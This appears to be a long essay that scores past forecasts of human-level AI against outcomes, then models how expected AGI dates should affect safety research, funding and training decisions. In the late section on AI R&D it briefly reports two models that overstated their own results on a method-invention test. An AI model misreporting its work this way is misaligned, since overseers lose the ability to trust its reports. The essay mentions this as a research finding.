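By December 2026 many of the dates in these forecasts had passed, and AI had reached some milestones decades earlier than researchers had expected. How much we can learn about a forecaster from this depends on what they predicted and how firmly.

### Ways to score a distant forecast

The simplest test of a forecast is whether its date has passed, but targets need to be judged differently. Armstrong and Sotala class a plan as a conditional prediction that it will succeed if somebody carries it out. If nobody does, the lack of results is not evidence that the plan would have failed.

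Probabilities are harder to score, because one outcome is rarely strong evidence against any forecaster. Suppose a cautious forecaster gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026 and a bold one gave 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the cautious forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the bold one 50%, so the result favours the cautious forecaster by 1.8 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should raise their confidence in the cautious forecaster only from 50% to 64%. If the bold forecaster had given 95%, the ratio would be 18 to 1.

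Legg's 2009 forecast for AGI had a peak of 2025 and a mean of 2028. On a log-normal curve with those values, about half of the probability falls before December 2026. He therefore gave roughly even odds that AGI would not have arrived by now, so if it hasn't, that is only weak evidence against the forecast. His older forecast, which named the single year 2025, has failed.

Forecasts of milestones on the way to human-level AI provide more outcomes to check. But these outcomes are useful evidence only if the milestones resemble the final goal, and several milestones that depend on the same trend provide little more evidence than one.

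### The predictions of 1956 to 1973

Muehlhauser (2016) found only one period of great optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973, and concluded that people commonly exaggerate even that one. He read several histories of AI and traced the best-known predictions to their original sources to test an argument skeptics often make, that the field has repeatedly promised human-level machines and so today's dates are probably too early as well.

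Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear in 1978, or by 2004, the end of his last forecast range. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was convinced that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In Michie's 1972 survey, 59% of respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within fifty years, a period that ended in 2022.

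The most extreme prediction of the period, which *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970, may be an invention. The magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article has clear errors elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon for months. Minsky later said he had agreed with a colleague's estimate of four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence of this that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981.

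After 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem such as configuring computer orders. The contractors who searched for old forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, where senior figures warned their colleagues against overselling.

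The history therefore contains only one failed wave of optimism about human-level AI, which is weak evidence for assuming that every later forecast is too early. Most early AI publications did not mention how fast the field would progress, so sceptical researchers may have left no record of their doubts. Readers in the 1960s also had a better reason for doubt than general distrust, because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods in 1965. Muehlhauser expected the critique to be weak but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

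### Dates set around 2000

The Singularity Institute's early dates have all passed. In 2001 it guessed that its final-stage AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but said this depended heavily on funding. The Institute never had close to the hundred million dollars a year that Yudkowsky had wanted, so it never tested the plan under the conditions he had described.

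Lack of money does not excuse two other wrong forecasts he made in this period, because both were about what other people would do. In 1999 he predicted that AI researchers would succeed by 2020 without him. He also expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet by 2010 at the latest.

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has not yet been proved wrong. Greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and four years of the range remain.

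### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil published enough dated predictions for others to count how many came true. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019, from computers in clothing to cancer treatment. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the description of 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit to judge them. Eighteen people offered and nine took part. Each rated the statements in a different random order, on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group did the same through Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers.

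| Scorer | Year predicted | Predictions counted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | — |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The science journalist John Rennie scrutinized Kurzweil's first count in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). The 102 predictions that Kurzweil counted as correct included 13 that he only expected to come true within a few years. Without them, his score drops to 82%. Much of the remaining disagreement over his score comes from how he interpreted his predictions. He had predicted eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes, and counted this as correct because a few such systems existed and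 he had never said they would be common. He had also predicted that people would commonly use translation software on the telephone, and defended this by pointing to apps that had appeared at the end of 2009.

Rennie also complained that some of Kurzweil's successful predictions had required no foresight. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 and be absorbed into clothing and surroundings. If he meant only that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, that was already happening when he spoke.

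The volunteers' scores have problems too. Armstrong's list has "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and the remark that local roads are still mostly conventional as separate predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for one of two predictions about a technology that had not arrived. Nobody scored another forecaster from 1999 the same way, so there is nothing to compare the 42% with. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance, given how specific many of the predictions were, but he admitted this was a subjective impression. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

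Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over twenty years than over ten. The volunteers who assessed his predictions for 2019 agreed unanimously on only five, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional images, and marked them all false. One of the best-rated predictions was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Two others, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, were false in 2019 but became true a few months later because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

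Some readers suggested correcting Kurzweil's dates by adding ten years or by doubling the time he allowed. In 2005 he forecast that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029, which these corrections would move to 2039 or 2053. Both dates already look too late, since chatbots hold fluent conversations on almost any subject. A commenter on Armstrong's results wrote in 2020 that Kurzweil had been much more accurate about software, such as speech recognition and neural networks, than about hardware and biology. If so, his wrong forecasts about virtual reality and cancer are poor evidence about his date for AI.

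### The milestones in the researcher surveys

AI Impacts' 2016 survey also collected dates for narrower tasks, many of which can now be scored. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median answers with what had happened by mid-2023. Six of the researchers' dates were too early and six were too late. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one task, beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside the range of dates they were 90% sure of.

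The 2022 survey put the same questions to a mostly new group, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came sooner than the median date and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some of the nine had happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

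Alexander suspects that people give much the same waiting time whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date for a milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if the wait had stayed the same. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, because a seven-year wait given in 2016 ended in 2023, just as chatbots became good at writing essays. The same habit made the 2022 group look foolish.

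The even balance of errors in the 2016 survey also depended on when Alexander checked it. In mid-2023 the forecasts with the latest dates were still unresolved, including two in mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. By 2022 the median dates had moved up to 2027 and 2037.

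AI has now passed the harder of these tests. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The paper appeared forty years before the 2016 median forecast and eleven years before the 2022 one. A system that can do this should handle a student contest easily, so the date of 2051 was probably at least twenty-five years too late.

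A forecast made less than a year ahead may also have been wrong. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by the summer she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous.

### Forecasts for 2025

Predictions for the coming year can be checked quickly, while the forecasters still remember their reasons. Epoch AI scored the 2025 forecasts that 421 people made in Dean and Lifland's survey. The table gives the main results, and its first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for testing AI models.

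| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
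| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for the benchmarks were good, though some people answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which left them less to predict. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold, even from its true level at the end of 2024, which was higher than the figure they were given. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical and nuclear danger to "high", but it did.

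People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The similar scores make sense if the two groups disagree about something that benchmarks don't measure. Lifland and Erdil, for example, differ by years or decades on when AGI will arrive, largely because they disagree about how much they can infer about AGI from a given benchmark score. Cotra, whose published median had been 2040, came third out of the 421 forecasters.

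The result is not evidence for or against a date of 2030. It is also weak evidence about real sceptics, because few of them took part.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's record is the most contested. In 2022 he wrote that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, feared that readers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

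The case rests on six examples, two of which Garfinkel regards as clear failures. One is the forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably cause human extinction, and the other is the Institute's hope of finishing an AI at about the same time. He admits that it may be unfair to bring up such an old forecast about nanotechnology, but considers it informative, partly because it so closely resembles Yudkowsky's later forecast about AI. Both times, Yudkowsky predicted that a new technology would soon kill everyone, with a confidence that few others shared.

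Garfinkel considered the next three examples more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement with modest computers, whose AI would rewrite its own code and quickly overtake the world. Garfinkel thought the arguments for this were far too weak for such an extreme claim, and that the enormous amounts of computing and data behind recent progress were evidence against it. He also argued that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps, and had relied too heavily on a mathematical argument about how rational agents behave. Garfinkel's last example was that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken account of his earlier mistakes.

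One reader compared this criticism to attacking somebody over old school essays. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he had since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. The Institute had called its 2001 date "only a guess". The reader still agreed with Yudkowsky on the disputed examples and was sure he could compile an equally damaging list for any leading figure in effective altruism.

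Garfinkel answered that few people start an organisation at twenty and devote years to a danger they believe is about to kill everyone. Disowning a forecast also doesn't remove it from a person's record, though learning from it should count in their favour. In his 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines, Yudkowsky quoted his own 1999 forecasts, attributing them to "a certain teenaged futurist". They put seed AI in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and he admitted that they were plainly wrong. He explained that almost nobody around him was putting probability distributions on forecasts at the time. But he declined to put probabilities on his current timeline in the same essay, so outsiders can't check whether he has become better calibrated.

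The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that many people with clean records have never made a big claim. He thought the main reason to defer to a thinker is to learn which ideas deserve attention, and that the effective altruists' move towards Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade was better evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement than anything on the list. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but denied that this made his probability estimates reliable.

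Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that some decisions depend on how likely AI is to kill everyone. If the chance is 99.99%, preventing a pandemic that would otherwise cause extinction helps in only one case in 10,000. If it is below 50%, preventing the pandemic helps in more than half. Ngo replied that one can correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give real weight to his general outlook. Both Ngo and Shah accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident, which was a large part of Garfinkel's case, but they disagreed about how to respond.

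Garfinkel later conceded that his main conclusion, about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky, needed more support than he had given it. He also conceded that he had called his examples cherry-picked without explaining how he chose them. They were the ones that came to mind after he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record. He said he would have qualified or dropped the example about rational agents. He stood by the claim that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

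That claim is plausible, but six examples chosen because they look bad can't show how strong the bias is. The two clear failures also provide not much more evidence than one would, since Yudkowsky wanted to finish the AI early partly because he expected nanotechnology so soon. Measuring the bias would require a full list of his dated predictions, including the successes, scored by people who did not choose them, as Armstrong arranged for Kurzweil.

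### The dates still open

Four of the older dates are still in the future: 2028 for Legg's AGI, 2029 for Kurzweil's machine that passes for human, 2030 for the end of Vinge's range and 2033 for the end of the period in Bostrom's abstract. Kurzweil's prediction looks the closest to coming true. He has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, so it will be formally judged.

Legg's date depends on whether AI can do the ordinary intellectual work that people do. The Remote Labor Index tests this fairly directly by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The odds of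 success had risen about 27-fold, from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10. Another rise of that size would take the score to about 95% by the end of 2027. The agent still fails on most projects, though, and those that remain may be the hardest.

If AGI has not arrived by December 2026, Legg's 2009 curve implies only about a one in four chance that it will arrive in the next two years. People who quote 2028 might expect a higher chance.

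According to The Decoder, Legg now expects AI to match most people at ordinary cognitive tasks before it reaches exceptional achievements. But AI already settles famous mathematical problems while failing at most freelance projects, so some exceptional abilities have arrived before some ordinary ones.

The achievements in mathematics matter more for Vinge's and Bostrom's dates, because both men were forecasting intelligence beyond the human level. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs an insight whose timing nobody can predict. A proof found with the help of AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. The month before, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).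 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, a remarkable rate for open research questions.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test closer to what a self-improving machine would need to do. Two leading models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists the gap between tidy and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure that gap are still unusual experiments,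 including a real café and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Given the evidence, 2028 is a reasonable but uncertain date for AGI in Legg's weaker sense. For superintelligence to arrive by 2030 or 2033, AI would have to become good at choosing research directions as well as solving problems that people have already stated. The recent acceleration makes that possible within a few years, but AI's poor results at inventing methods are the best reason to doubt it.

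### Whether the errors ran in one direction

The failed dates from around 2000 were all too early. The forecasts from the 2010s and early 2020s that events have shown to be wrong were mostly too late. Researchers expected AI to reach top-level mathematics decades later than it did. On Metaculus, the median date for the easier form of AGI was once 2055. It fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose again, and dropped sharply in April 2022 when Google showed that larger language models kept improving. According to Alexander, if the mid-2023 estimate is right, the estimate from three years earlier was about 25 years too late.

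The early forecasts that proved too optimistic were about matching or exceeding the whole of human intelligence, while most of the later ones that proved too pessimistic were about particular skills. The apparent swing from too much optimism to too little therefore compares forecasts of different things. The same technology could master particular skills sooner than expected and still take longer than expected to match human intelligence as a whole. If machines first do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2061, the researchers of 2016 will have been exactly right about human-level AI, even though their forecast for mathematics was forty years too late.

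The forecasters also changed, from a handful of enthusiasts around 2000 to the hundreds of conference authors, with no special interest in the question, who answered the 2016 survey. Enthusiasts have continued to predict progress too early. Measurable progress in 2025 was slower than in the AI 2027 scenario, although AI companies' revenue grew much faster than the typical forecaster expected.

A forecaster therefore can't improve a date just by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years to correct for past errors. Alexander warns that people who hear that forecasts are unreliable tend to use this as an excuse to move the date in the direction they already favoured.

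## How an expected date should affect concern and effort, in theory

An expected date for superintelligence can matter to someone deciding what to work on this year, even if it may be wrong by decades. How much it should matter depends on how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, and on how much of today's work would still be useful when superintelligence arrived. Someone's expected date therefore doesn't determine their plans, and people whose dates are decades apart can make the same ones.

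### Whether a distant date is a reason not to worry

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for leaving the problem alone. In an early 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought such an AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, too far for him to know how to work on the problem productively. He expected human-level AI to need significantly different algorithms, since translation programs had processed almost every text available in both English and Chinese, yet translated far worse than people who had read a fraction as much. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he said he didn't object to committees studying the danger but did not want to sit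 on one.

Ng claimed that the danger is centuries away and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Few experts shared his view of the date. The median in Müller and Bostrom's poll, a couple of years earlier, was 2040. The second claim, if true, would be reason enough not to start yet, even if the danger were ten years away. But Ng offered little support for it beyond the fact that he couldn't think of any useful work himself.

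The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Ng in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Russell argued that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a way to deflect it, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take. He also thought Ng had the wrong analogy. Companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, so the situation was more like moving humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

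Russell's argument works for a date fifty or even a hundred years away, provided that the solution might take about that long and that people can begin on it before they know what the machine will look like. The asteroid comparison makes the second condition look too easy to meet, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit decades ahead but nobody can examine a superintelligence that does not exist. Russell answered that researchers could already see one fault to fix. They were designing machines to pursue fixed objectives, and people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly. If future machines share that fault, researchers can work on it before those machines exist.

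Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, set a much nearer cutoff for concern than Ng did. He surveyed experts, found that most put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon". *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that a catastrophe isn't safe to ignore just because most experts think it is more than 25 years away.

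Bostrom's "When Machines Outsmart Humans" (*Futures*, 2003) makes a case for concern that doesn't depend on a particular date. It argues that anyone who described the world of 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well be false. Its case for taking the possibility seriously requires that the chance be more than negligible and the consequences very large. The chance can be more than negligible even if the median date is late. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the median is a century away, there is still a 29% chance of arrival within fifty years. The argument doesn't establish that engineers can do anything yet, but Bostrom was writing mainly for philosophers and people who think about policy, who can study human-level AI before anyone can build it.

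### Waiting for a signal

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that people can't plan to start work once AGI is clearly near, because that moment will never come. It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks people who see smoke hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

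He expected the signs of AGI to always be open to dispute. When a computer beats the world chess champion, people learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Even the inventors of a technology can miss the signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know less than its members, so they will be more surprised.

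Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant based the claim on a model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panelists for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring at least 80% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in which a program works out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and it rose to about 70% within a few months.

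None of this requires AGI to be close, but it does require that there be useful work to do. Yudkowsky cited three published research agendas as examples, and told anyone who thought them worthless to spend two hours trying to think of better ones. He also had to assume that people who put the work off now would do so again when the next uncertain sign appeared. His evidence came from raising money for the Singularity Institute, where people who had planned to give "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" when the time came.

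The examples of Wright and Fermi are weak evidence by themselves, because Yudkowsky chose them as people who had been surprised. He granted that people had also said "fifty years" and been right. A LessWrong reader argued the same point better by comparing the wait for AI to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. After every failed roll, the expected wait is still twenty rolls, just as some forecasts always put AI twenty years away. An expert who says "twenty years" a year before AGI arrives may therefore have made no mistake, and even perfect forecasters might give no warning.

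Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so a group could choose a milestone in advance and train itself to react. Etzioni later proposed milestones of this kind, which he called canaries. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that canaries help only if they are reached well before AGI. How much time is enough depends on how long the preparations take, which Russell said nobody knows.

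Events since 2017 have gone partly as Yudkowsky expected. He imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. Chatbots now can, yet experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. But he also thought that saying AGI might be ten years away would become respectable only very shortly before it arrived, if at all, and that heads of major AI groups would still be mocking the fear of extinction then. Hassabis and others who run such groups now openly predict AGI within a few years. Either AGI is very close, or opinion has moved further without an agreed signal than Yudkowsky thought it could.

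### What to do early and what to leave until later

Someone who decides to start now must still choose what to work on. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the value of an hour's work at different times on reducing risks that could destroy humanity or its future. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that the danger lay in another part of AI, that policy mattered more, or that the AI industry would have done the work anyway. Had she waited, she could have chosen better and used better tools.

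Ord weighed this against four reasons for working early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course sooner. A person who acquires a skill early has more years to use it. Early work can also increase a movement's money and recruits, and he thought an hour spent building the movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to be done in sequence, just as a skyscraper has to be built floor by floor, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. He was least sure of this last reason because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

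Ord concluded that people should first set directions, build skills and recruit, and leave most specialist research for later. He found it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much value. Some early research was still worthwhile, but mainly for its side effects, such as showing whether the risk was credible or attracting academics to the field.

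This order of work depends on the date. Ord took his dates from Müller and Bostrom's poll and so assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows 10% a year is 17 times as large after 30 years but only about twice as large after eight. An earlier date also makes nearsightedness less of a problem, because the dangerous system is more likely to resemble existing ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to be relevant if timelines are short. An earlier date therefore weakens the case for recruiting and strengthens the case for research, even if the danger is no greater.

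### When to spend money

Donors face a similar choice, since money they do not spend can earn interest. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model to find the best rate of spending. Stripped to its simplest form, it has three equations:

dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ p(t) × 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

M is the funder's money, r the rate at which it grows, x the amount spent each year, and R the stock of safety research. The exponent η is less than 1, so each extra dollar spent in a year buys less research than the one before. Cook's guess for research was 0.3, so doubling a year's budget increases that year's progress by only 23%. In the last equation, p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, and the fraction is the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives then. That chance stays low while there is little research,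 rises steeply around R₀ and then levels off. The steepness of the rise is set by l. The funder chooses x in each year to make U, the total chance of success, as large as possible. The full model adds spending on influence over AI developers, and a discount for other catastrophes that might make the work useless.

The table gives the best average rate of spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money each year.

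| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that effective altruists were spending at most 3% a year on AI risk, less than any figure in the table. Spending should be fastest for a hard problem with a median of 2030 and slowest for a hard problem with a median of 2050. Because the curve for success is S-shaped, a little research on a hard problem accomplishes almost nothing. A funder with decades to spare therefore does better to save until it can afford enough research to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with eight years doesn't have time to let its money grow.

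The model also estimates how much advance warning would help. Compared with no warning, six months' warning raised the chance of success by 36% in relative terms, and a year's warning raised it by 56%. The funder could spend a tenth of its money in six months and a fifth in a year. If Yudkowsky is right that no alarm will sound, funders cannot count on either gain.

The percentages are much less certain than they look. The user has to supply about forty inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his guesses, "sometimes no more". The model doesn't properly account for safety research that other people pay for, which matters most if AGI is far away, and it assumes the funder can't delay AGI. It also treats the growth of savings as certain. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as effective altruist wealth, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency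 exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after the paper appeared. The risk of losing savings this way is a reason to spend sooner, whatever one thinks about AI.

In a second version of the model, the funder begins to spend at full speed only after the most likely year for AGI has passed. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. The result follows from the model's assumptions, because waiting is better for as long as the movement grows faster than the chance of AGI declines. A reader who finds the result absurd should probably doubt the assumed growth.

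In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken date. A funder that went from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changed its spending to match, did 40% better by the model's measure. A correction in the opposite direction improved the result by 20%. Small changes in confidence made little difference to the best schedule, especially for a funder that began about evenly divided. These results suggest that a funder should revise its plans when it comes to expect a very different date, but not whenever a new AI system shifts its odds by a few percentage points.

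AI companies face the same question over months instead of decades. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research, and safety research. In the baseline case, the company gets nearly all of the possible benefit by choosing well when to shift computing power from customers to safety research. Shifting it from capability research, which delays the finished system, matters more if the company loses a lot by taking computing power from customers or loses little by delaying.

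### Planning for early dates because effort counts for more

A person can think AGI will probably come late and still have good reason to plan for it coming early. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor separate the probability of each scenario from its leverage, the effect that work would have if that scenario happened. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance to AGI within eight years and an 80% chance to a later date. If her work would do five times as much good in the early case, the early case contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the expected benefit and the late case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She should then lean towards plans that help if AGI comes early, even though she thinks the late case is four times as likely. If her work would do less than four times as much good in the early case, she should lean towards plans for the late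 one.

The usual reason for expecting work to matter more if AGI comes soon is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Take a field of 100 people that grows 20% a year. It will do about 1,650 person-years of work in eight years, and about 118,000 in thirty. If every doubling of the total is equally valuable, an extra person-year today is worth about 70 times as much in the eight-year case. People who expect a rushed transition to be more dangerous also argue that there would be more risk to remove. The LessWrong discussion *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* adds that a war or another disaster may ruin long-range plans before they produce results.

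The factor of 70 assumes that the researcher does direct work. If she instead recruits someone, and that addition grows along with the field, she will have added about four people after eight years and about 237 after thirty. MacAskill and Taylor argue more generally that later dates allow more time to build up resources and understand the problem. They also argue that the value of avoiding an AI takeover depends on how good the future would then be, which may differ between early and late arrival. In *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the forum version of their note, they conclude that the answer depends on which problem a person works on and with what resources.

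Greater danger doesn't guarantee that extra effort will achieve more, either. If alignment is so hard that eight years of work would leave the chance of success near zero, extra effort achieves little in the early case and more in the late one. This corresponds to the flat part of Cook and Corlouer's curve. They found that a funder who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save for a later date. They also found an opposite case, where a funder whose median date for AGI is 2050 should spend heavily at once because influence over AI developers is essential and will quickly fade or become expensive.

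How neglected the early scenarios are is an empirical question, and the answer may have changed as more people came to expect AGI soon. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. Until someone does, any estimate of the neglectedness factor is a guess.

The argument also makes it harder to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. A funder who spends as if AGI will arrive in 2030 may expect it in 2045 but think that money does more good if AGI arrives early. Someone who plans for 2030 every working day may also gradually come to expect AGI that year.

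### A five-year training course

Suppose someone can start safety work today or first take a five-year course that would make them better at it. Suppose also that the work is useful only until AGI arrives, and that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. If the median arrival date is M years away, the chance that AGI arrives before the course ends is 1 − 2^(−5/M), which is 11% for a median of 30 years and 35% for a median of eight.

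If AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, anyone who finishes the course before it arrives can then expect as many useful years as they could when they started. The course therefore reduces expected working time by 11% or 35%. To make up for this, yearly output after the course must be about 12% or 54% higher than it would have been without the course.

| | Median 30 years away | Median 8 years away |
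|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival each year | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Chance that AGI arrives during the course | 11% | 35% |
| Expected useful years without the course | 43 | 11.5 |
| Expected useful years after the course | 39 | 7.5 |
| Rise in yearly output needed | 12% | 54% |
| The same if the career ends after 40 years in any case | 22% | 57% |

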